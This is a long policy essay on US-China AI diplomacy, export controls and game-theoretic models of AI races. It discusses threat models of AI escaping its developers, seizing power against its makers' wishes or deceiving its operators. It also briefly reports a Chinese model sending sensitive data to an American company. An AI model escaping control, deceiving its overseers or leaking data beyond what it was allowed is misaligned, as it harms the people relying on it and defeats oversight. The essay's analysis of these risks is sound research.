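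Bessent told Axios that his talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng had covered the shared risks of uncontrolled AI agents and of terrorists or criminals using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He described American policy as "safe acceleration". When his interviewer raised company executives' warnings that they could lose control of their models, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." He thinks the companies are responsible for safety. The government's reviews of new models are voluntary, although officials reserve the right to step in (Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

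In a speech on 10 November he added that the two governments expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which describes the speech, recalls that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. So the administration accepts limits that don't slow it down, such as a line for reporting accidents, but hasn't yet accepted one that would.

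The administration also does not want an international body to set the limits. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected any central control of AI by international organisations. This leaves direct talks between Washington and Beijing, but China says it wants the main rules to be made elsewhere.

Since 2019, the European Union has described China as a partner, a competitor and a systemic rival. It wants to "de-risk", a term Bessent also uses, its trade with China without cutting it off. The EU has also set a legal safety minimum for AI. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among them. The law applies to American and Chinese companies alike if they offer such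 models in Europe, so companies from both countries can face the same rule without a US-China agreement. But the EU has little power over models that developers never offer in Europe, which may include the most dangerous ones.

### Four meanings of "healthy"

These speakers use similar words for at least four different things.

| What "healthy" means | Who has asked for it | Do US export controls fit? |
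|---|---|---|
| Open access to chips and markets | Xi; the Chinese government in its 2025 plan | No |
| No attempt to hold the other side back | China's foreign and commerce ministries | Not in their present form |
| A common safety minimum | Bessent, Xi, the EU | Yes |
| No spread of the rivalry into military crisis | Biden, Xi | Yes, though they add to the tension |

Open access is the most demanding requirement, because it would oblige an American company to sell its best chips to a Chinese competitor. Nobody in Washington has offered this, though the limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China are a partial concession.

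A weaker requirement is that states not try to hold each other back. A country can decline to sell a product, for example to keep it from a foreign army, without wanting to slow the buyer's whole economy. Export controls limited to military customers would meet this requirement. The current ones don't, because they cover ordinary companies and American officials have said openly that they want to preserve a lead. Narrower controls would be hard to enforce, however, since the same chip can train a translation model or a targeting system.

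Both governments could set a safety minimum, such as required tests for loss of control, even if they did not trade with each other at all. In *Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026), Cai Cuihong, a professor of international relations at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes what China might accept. Cai proposes that the two countries compare how they classify risks, report accidents and test models, and that they discuss red lines for AI in nuclear command.

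Cai also says China should not treat American test results as international standards or let safety checks become "intrusive audits" of a model's weights, training data or core engineering. The worry about trade secrets is reasonable, but ruling out such audits makes the minimum hard to enforce, because an outsider who can't examine a model closely has to take the developer's word for much of what it can do.

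Another weakness of a safety minimum is that it makes each step safer without limiting how many steps developers take in a year. If the tests are good and developers comply with them, the minimum may be enough. If AI improves so fast that nobody knows what to test for, both countries could pass every test and still lose control of it.

The last meaning, keeping the rivalry from becoming a military crisis, has the widest support and the least to do with how companies develop AI. Xi returned to it at the White House when he warned of the Thucydides trap, the idea that war often follows when a rising power threatens to displace an established one. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such an agreement reduces the risk of nuclear war without slowing work on frontier models.

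Only the third meaning given at the start of this section stops companies from gaining time in ways that harm everyone. American and Chinese officials also now sound more alike on this meaning than on the others.

### Is it a way of asking for chips?

American sceptics can argue that "healthy competition" is China's polite way of asking the US to lift its export controls, and they have plenty of evidence. AP reported that Xi wanted looser limits on advanced chips when he came to Washington. Chinese leaders have paired appeals for safety with demands for access in nearly every major statement since 2023. In April 2026, China's foreign ministry told Washington to "stop technological coercion" (CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026)).

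But Beijing has so far not held back on AI safety to get chips, which suggests that chips are not all it wants. It has used talks as leverage before. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control to protest against American arms sales to Taiwan. Yet in September 2026 it agreed to an incident channel while the chip export controls were in force. On 16 November Washington closed the loophole for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Three days later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and again asked for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language report. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes left open.

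This is modest evidence that China wants safety talks for their own sake, because China gives up little by talking and may still hope that friendly talks will help it get chips later. The 2024 episode also suggests that a quarrel over Taiwan could end the AI talks even if both governments valued them. In Shenzhen, Xi warned Trump to act correctly on Taiwan to avoid serious upheaval in the relationship.

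Beijing's motives don't determine whether its proposals are good. A country can want chips and also be right that both sides need a way to report accidents. Washington can agree to accident reporting while refusing the request for chips.

### Is it a cover for containment?

Chinese critics make the reverse accusation. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook", superficially about global security but "packed with containment provisions". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked a more practical question. If Washington wants China to cooperate on frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" ABC News quotes both in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

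The accusation is right that the United States wants to keep China behind in AI. But Sullivan, Bessent and Trump have all said so in public, so American guardrails accompany that policy rather than disguise it.

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. During that period, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a crisis hotline, banned most kinds of nuclear tests, agreed on rules for their warships, and limited their missiles. None of this required the United States to sell computers to the Soviet Union. Cooperation on AI could likewise start with accident warnings and testing methods, which don't require trade in chips.

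The precedent is weaker for limits on capability. By the time the superpowers capped their missiles in 1972, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, so the cap did not leave it far behind. A cap on AI capability today would keep China in second place. Chinese officials therefore have good reason to treat such a cap very differently from a shared accident hotline, even if they take the dangers seriously.

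Countries can also use safety standards against foreign competitors. If American testers write the tests and foreign customers rely on them, a Chinese company can lose its market over a poor result. At the G7 summit in June 2026, the Trump administration and leading AI executives discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global AI standards, and China is not a member of the G7. Cai sensibly insists that neither side should write the rules for the other to obey. If both countries helped design the tests, it would be harder to dismiss them as containment, and harder for either government to bias them towards its own companies.

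Some writers in the Chinese state press treat the accusations on both sides as part of the problem. Edemilson Paraná, in Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), likens the cycle of American restrictions and Chinese self-reliance to a security dilemma. He proposes regular dialogue about incidents, cyber risks and where humans must stay in control. He acknowledges that the rivalry is real, which makes his argument more persuasive than the usual appeals to mutual trust.

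### Does Beijing really fear loss of control?

If Chinese leaders don't believe that AI could escape human control, they will sign safety agreements only for other benefits and drop them when those benefits end. Several Chinese experts say the concern is real. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, argued in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (2025) that Chinese leaders see safety as a condition of progress. He cited Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who had compared AI safety to a car's brakes because nobody can accelerate with confidence without them. Cai names loss of control in autonomous systems as one of the issues the two governments should discuss.

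Chinese scientists were worried about the dangers of advanced AI before expressing that worry became useful in diplomacy. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other prominent Chinese researchers joined Western colleagues in calling for red lines, including one against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval. Their call is strong evidence that the scientists are concerned, but weaker evidence that the politicians they advise share the concern.

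Xi himself took up the question in his Shanghai speech. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified the speech as Xi's first known reference to losing control of AI in particular. She cautioned that Chinese officials, who have long wanted AI to be "controllable", may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. She found it unclear whether the leadership worries, as many safety researchers do, about AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

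The Communist Party certainly has another fear, that AI will weaken its hold on information. China's spy chief warned in September that opponents could use AI for "cognitive" warfare against the government. Both fears might lead to stricter testing before release, so a new rule wouldn't by itself show which fear prompted it. But a test for forbidden political opinions won't detect a model that deceives its operators, so American negotiators could learn more about Beijing's intentions from what its regulators test for than from how often Xi mentions "control".

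Events may also have changed Chinese officials' minds. Bessent says they hadn't realised how powerful their own open models were until the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. This is an American negotiator's account of Chinese thinking, so it deserves some caution, but it is plausible because a leak of Chinese secrets to an American company would alarm those officials whatever they thought about superintelligence.

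Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers a simpler explanation in the same forum. While Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the dangers of the most capable systems as a distant problem. Now that those models are approaching the frontier, Beijing has to deal with the dangers itself, and it also benefits from looking responsible to foreign customers. Lu left open whether the new tone would lead to action, and noted that China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. China would lose some of its open models' foreign users under such rules, so adopting them would be much better evidence of real concern than another speech.

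## The case for slowing down together, and the view that there is no single race

Guardrails leave companies free to develop AI as fast as they can. Some critics of racing think speed is the main danger and want states to slow down together. Others doubt that states are racing at all, and think calling it a race leads to bad policy. Both groups reject the slogan "whoever wins AI wins", but their reasons partly contradict each other.

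The idea of a joint slowdown has support inside the companies that build frontier models. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories include Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wanted the option to slow down because AI may soon automate AI research, and its capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also wrote that competitive pressure keeps each company and country from slowing down alone.

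The signatories don't all see the rivalry the same way. Leo Gao of OpenAI called it a "deadly race" that nobody is willing to leave unilaterally. Christian Ryan of Anthropic wanted American backing for the effort partly to protect "the liberties of the free world".

### Why racing might hurt the winner

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is bad even for the country most likely to win. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. They define racing as developing AI with the main aim of reaching AGI before others. People who favour racing usually believe that AGI is feasible soon, that it will give its owner a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate every other state), that the wrong owner would be a disaster, and that a rival is racing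 or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at first grant all of this and still find racing too dangerous.

They describe five catastrophes that hasty development makes more likely:

- AGI takes power against its makers' wishes.
- A person or group uses obedient AGI to dominate the world.
- A frightened state starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid disruptions pile up until institutions collapse.
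- People hand decisions to AI bit by bit, because anyone who refuses loses out to a competitor, until nobody can take those decisions back.

Alignment research, the technical work of making AI do what its makers intend, directly addresses only the danger that AI will act against their intentions. Addressing the other dangers also requires laws, treaties and new habits, and parliaments can't speed up their work to match faster progress in AI.

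Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so faster progress helps them too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. A government could make up for this by assigning twice as many people and chips to safety, but a government in a race has strong reasons to use them elsewhere. Tests for dangerous capabilities also lose most of their value if nobody can stop development after a bad result.

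Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether winning the race would let a country dominate its rivals. If AI advanced through 30 levels, a country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. They argue that a large gap would be hard to open, because the rival could distil the leader's models, steal them or sabotage its data centres. They rate AI companies' security in 2025 at two or three on a five-level scale, where five means a company can keep out the most capable states.

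They summarise the argument in payoff tables, which can be combined into one. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter.

| What happens | Racers' view | After counting the dangers | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing still never does worse than restraint. Both bring 3 if the rival holds back, and if the rival races, racing brings 1 and restraint brings 0. With these payoffs, a government that even slightly doubts its rival will hold back should race, so the payoffs don't make the case against racing by themselves.

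A race might end in human extinction, which may well be worse than a rival's victory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but leave it out of their numbers. If they included it, "both race" could fall below 0, and restraint would then be the better choice even against a racing rival.

They also argue that a country's choice affects what its rival does. Suppose there is an 80% chance that China holds back if the United States does, but only a 30% chance if the United States races. If we take the numbers in the last column at face value, restraint is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and racing is worth 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6. But if the chance is 50% whatever the United States does, restraint is worth 1.5 and racing is worth 2. So unless extinction is a serious possibility, the case for restraint depends on how much American behaviour changes Chinese behaviour.

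Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest deterrence and cooperation as two ways to influence a rival. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors have proposed a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival project that gets close to superintelligence. This might give states more time, but if cyberattacks stopped working, the only remaining threat would be to fire missiles at data centres, possibly those of a nuclear power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore put more hope in cooperation, such as joint safety research and agreed rules for testing, with penalties large enough to outweigh the gains from breaking the rules.

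### Three risks of a race

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the argument to the United States and China. They warn that a race could end with a rival overtaking the United States, with a war, or with humanity losing control of AI.

At most one country can win a race, and it might not be the United States. Racing makes defeat more likely if it provokes a rival that wasn't trying to win. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. This is the weakest part of their argument, because a rival can also overtake a country that slows down, and because the point doesn't apply if China is already racing.

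Racing could lead to war in several ways. Armies would automate sooner, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might let AI decide when to launch its missiles, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments could each believe that they would win a war. And a state that saw its rival's AI improving explosively might attack before it was too late. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

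Rendall and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. So the danger of war may stay low until one side has clear evidence that the other is about to pull far ahead, and then rise very quickly.

Losing control of AI is the risk that earlier arms races did not have. Racing leaves less time for safety research and draws people and money away from it. It encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to hold public debate or do joint research with the rival. It also rewards whoever drops precautions, and a single reckless developer could cause disaster for everyone. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks and his co-authors that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather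 than fall behind.

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner cited the same danger as a reason to race. In 2024 he wrote that the United States should build a healthy lead and then "cash in" part of it on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without China attacking first, and then to frighten or disarm China with acceptable losses.

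Rendall and colleagues recommend something milder than a worldwide halt. Others have proposed halts and limits, including the AI Futures Project's Plan A and several draft treaties, but Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They would start with safety research, shared if possible. Even a country working alone has reason to publish what it learns, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

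### Is China racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, calls the idea of a US-China race for global dominance "the most dangerous fiction". "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. He finds that almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger versions of this idea. In his view, the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

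Many of the people who describe AI as a race with China benefit from describing it that way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research by Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, gives examples. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided that this was just a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage. These interests are a good reason to check the claims about China, but they don't show that the claims are wrong.

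China's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through many industries, mainly to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Even this may be a weaker commitment than it seems, since the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose AI". China's top economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government also has not gathered the country's compute into one project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require.

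However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a step towards superintelligence. Transformer plays down these ambitions because Chinese companies invest so much less, comparing the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu raised in its funding rounds and stock market listing with the $13 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI. But this comparison leaves out large companies that can pay for AI from their own revenue, such as Alibaba, which pledged in 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years.

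China's focus on everyday uses may also reflect a shortage more than a preference. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs to bet everything on scale when they have fewer advanced chips and less money. If they get more chips, their strategy could change. Published plans also can't rule out a secret programme.

Beijing does seem to prioritise the wide use of AI, and there is no public sign of a crash programme to build superintelligence. But much the same is true of Washington, which has no central AGI project and has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". American companies are racing anyway, and Chinese companies are only months behind them. A country can reach superintelligence even if its government never set out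 to.

### Is there a finish line?

Even if both governments want to win, there may be no final victory. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises Washington for treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". American officials have disagreed about what winning means. Transformer reports that some of Biden's officials feared that the first country to build AGI would dominate for good. Trump's adviser David Sacks said that America wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack". AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares this kind of economic victory to securing oil, not to building nuclear weapons. A country that comes second in a contest for customers loses money and influence, but it survives and can try again.

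Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, explain why a lead in models may matter less than people expect. They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will set the pace of change. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them. Two of them had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). If they are right, the country that reforms its hospitals, factories and ministries fastest will gain the most, even if its models are slightly older. China's AI+ Initiative would then be a sensible way to compete rather than a sign that China isn't competing.

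They therefore disagree with advocates of a joint slowdown. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) splits the usual view of superintelligence into three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world almost at once. Advocates of a slowdown usually take all three seriously, and so do many people who want to win the race. Kapoor and colleagues take automated research seriously but doubt the sudden transformation. They are surprised that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share its belief in all-powerful superintelligence and therefore focus on slowing capabilities. Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into society's resilience to harm from AI, which they call the most neglected defence.

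The disagreement matters for diplomacy. If the first country to build superintelligence can dominate the rest, few things are more urgent than an agreement on how fast to develop AI. Otherwise, years of negotiation could take attention away from more useful work. The talks could even backfire, because a government that asks for a limit on superintelligence signals to its rival that superintelligence is worth having.

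Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on both views, which weakens part of their case. If a small lead doesn't bring dominance, a country gains less by racing, but its rivals also have less reason to attack it, and a would-be conqueror has less power to misuse. The risk of losing control remains, because an AI system could escape its developers even if they couldn't have used it to dominate anyone. Slow institutions may not offer much protection against that either, since an escaped AI system might ignore the drug trials and purchasing rules that slow down people who obey them. The case for slowing down together is therefore stronger when it is based on loss of control than on fear of conquest.

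### The reply from those who want to win

According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, American supporters of racing need to show that America's best bet is to try to build AI that would give it a decisive advantage, even if doing so provokes its rivals.

Their best reply uses the sceptics' own evidence. If China develops AI mainly for its economy rather than out of fear of the United States, American restraint wouldn't slow it down much. In the calculation above, the probability that China holds back would be about the same whatever Washington did, and racing would be the better choice. Chinese companies would keep working, and might be the first to reach dangerous capabilities that Beijing had not planned for.

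Supporters can add that a government can change its intentions faster than it can build data centres. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to recognise the importance of AGI at some point, and a government that mostly wants better factories today could start a crash AGI programme next year. Even Amodei (2026), who wants the industry to slow down, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI may simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

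This reply works well against a unilateral American slowdown, but less well against a joint one, in which each country holds back only while it can see that the other is doing the same. The petition calls for the tools that would make a joint slowdown possible.

The reply also gives the United States less reason to hurry than the reply's supporters suggest. If Beijing is more interested in factories than in superintelligence, American companies have more time to test their models. To justify cutting corners, supporters would have to show that China is racing towards superintelligence and would continue whatever the United States did. So far there is little public evidence of that.

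## Why a race can make careful developers careless

A developer that would rather be careful may still cut corners if a rival close behind could win by doing so first. Philosophers and economists have modeled this mathematically. Their models are far too simple to predict what the US or Chinese government will do, but they show which facts the argument depends on.

### How much safety a leader can afford

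The best-known model comes from three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which became a journal article in 2016, imagined teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team decides once how careful to be. The model uses four quantities:

- Capability is how good a team is at building AI.
- Safety, *s*, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions cost speed, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.
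- The lead, Δ, is the gap in capability between the best team and the next one.
- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team dislikes another team's success. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0, it doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. The follower's AI then works with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore overtakes when

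*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*

which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The most safety the leader can afford without losing the race is therefore *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 without giving the follower a reason to overtake. At 0.4, the follower would get 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by overtaking and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by conceding. At 0.6, it would get 0.4 by overtaking and only 0.3 by conceding. The leader would choose complete safety if it were alone, but it accepts a 60% chance of disaster because the follower is close behind.

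This supports Anthropic's claim that a bigger lead gives the leader room to be careful. Doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. Halving enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 has the same effect. But a policy that widens the lead may also make the rival more hostile. If chip controls raised the lead to 0.3 but also raised enmity to 0.75, safety would stay at 0.4. Nobody knows how to convert a lead of seven months into a value of Δ, so we can't use the model to work out which effect of the controls is larger.

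More competitors usually make things worse, because the best two teams are likely to be closer in capability. When enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Extra teams then reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

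In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached a similar result by assuming that companies share a fixed pool of resources, such as chips and researchers. In their model, dividing the pool among more companies moves resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, companies keep racing even though they would expect to lose by reaching AGI. Each would prefer that nobody reached AGI, but if somebody will, it wants to be first.

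### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that rivals are often no safer when they know each other's strength, even though this knowledge should keep them from panicking over imaginary threats. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams under the paper's formulas. The maximum capability, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

| What each team knows | Skill matters a lot, bitter rivals (µ = 2, *e* = 1) | Skill matters little, milder rivals (µ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5) |
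|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In both cases, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know where it stands has no particular reason to think that cutting safety a little would win it the race. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones cut safety to improve their chances. If every team's capability is known to all, even strong teams do so when they are close together. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the numbers assumed.

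Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins, but research is partly luck. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager let the state with the lower score win sometimes. This happens less often as a parameter *m*, which they call decisiveness, increases. If one state's score is 0.2 higher, its chance of winning is about 55% when *m* is 1 and 88% when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, their model becomes the same as Armstrong and colleagues'.

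They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then brings a larger increase in the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's strength. In one example with high enmity, shared knowledge makes disaster more likely when decisiveness (*m*) is above 6 and less likely when it is below. States compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but they sacrifice safety when they learn that they are close. When luck plays a large part, even close rivals gain little by sacrificing safety, so the reduction in competition between distant rivals has the stronger effect.

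Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles but kept the real numbers secret. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented that race. But information can also intensify a race. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Americans learned that they were slightly behind and sped up a satellite programme to which President Eisenhower had given low priority. These cases help explain the model but are weak tests of it, because a missile build-up also has causes that the model leaves out.

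Frontier AI looks more like Sputnik, because Chinese and American models are months apart and anyone can look up their scores. The race may also be fairly decisive, because developers have a good idea of how extra compute improves a model. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought in 2023 that hype about rapid progress could increase the danger by making states believe that a small lead would decide the race. Progress since then has been real, which makes that belief harder to dismiss.

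They also considered races in which either side's experiments can cause a disaster. This fits AI better than assuming that only the winner is dangerous, because a company in second place can also lose control of a model. When enmity is high in such a race, both sides take less care, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions while its rival gets part of the benefit. A state that worries a lot about disasters also becomes less careful when its rival worries less. Americans who believe that Beijing would accept more risk therefore have a reason to expect worse safety at home as well.

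A long lead may not make the follower more cautious. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, earlier work by Stafford and others followed a race over time and found that a larger gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) explains part of this. A moderately hostile follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If that restraint depends on moderate hostility, trying to get far ahead of a bitter enemy could push that enemy into using a technology it doesn't understand.

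### When a country would choose to pause

In the Oxford model, no outcome is worse for a team than a disaster, but a rival's success is just as bad if the rivalry is bitter enough. Many people, though, would say that losing control of superintelligence is much worse than losing to another country. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues asked when a government with that view would pause out of self-interest in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

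In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. Racing adds 0.15 to a country's effective capability, but if that country wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. Pausing removes the danger. A safe victory is worth 1 and, in the winner-takes-all version, defeat is worth 0. Loss of control is worth −*C* to both countries. If *C* is 1, losing control is worse than defeat by the same amount that victory is better than defeat.

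The formulas in the paper's appendix give the value of *C* at which each country prefers to pause. The table applies them to a race in which the stronger country usually wins.

| | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two level countries | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| Frontrunner with a lead of 0.2 | Any *C* | *C* above 1.4 |
| Laggard 0.2 behind | *C* above 3.6 | *C* above 16.4 |

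If the countries are level and *C* is below 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in the stag hunt described earlier, where each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, both pause even without trust.

When one country has a clear lead and *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion", and it is what opponents of an American pause fear. But above 3.6 both countries pause. The frontrunner would pause whatever the laggard did, and the laggard, knowing this, prefers a safe defeat to a gamble. So two countries that don't trust each other can reach a mutual pause at a lower value of *C* when one is clearly ahead (3.6) than when they are level (8.9).

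These thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. For level countries, they fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2 if the result of the race is twice as uncertain, and to 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning. People who doubt that AI has a finish line therefore have a reason to think restraint is easier, even if they consider it unnecessary.

The model makes pausing look more attractive than it would be in practice. A country that pauses can still win, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe, so "pausing" resembles extremely careful development more than a ban. The 15% is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base loosely on surveys of researchers. The game also ends as soon as one country succeeds.

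The paper also argues that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the safety institutes that followed. This is its weakest part, since Trump dismissed similar warnings in September 2026. Two of the seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Neither point affects the algebra, in which each government supplies its own value for *C*.

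Governments can also change their minds during a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that continuously adjust their speed, and suggest that the results might apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, below the companies' top speed of 1. Danger begins when the best model gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and usually grows as the gap widens. A disaster ends both companies' profits. In this model, pacing means advancing no faster than safety research.

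A company's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's capability rises. The companies' behaviour depends on the hazard, the chance of disaster per unit of time while they race.

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
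- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

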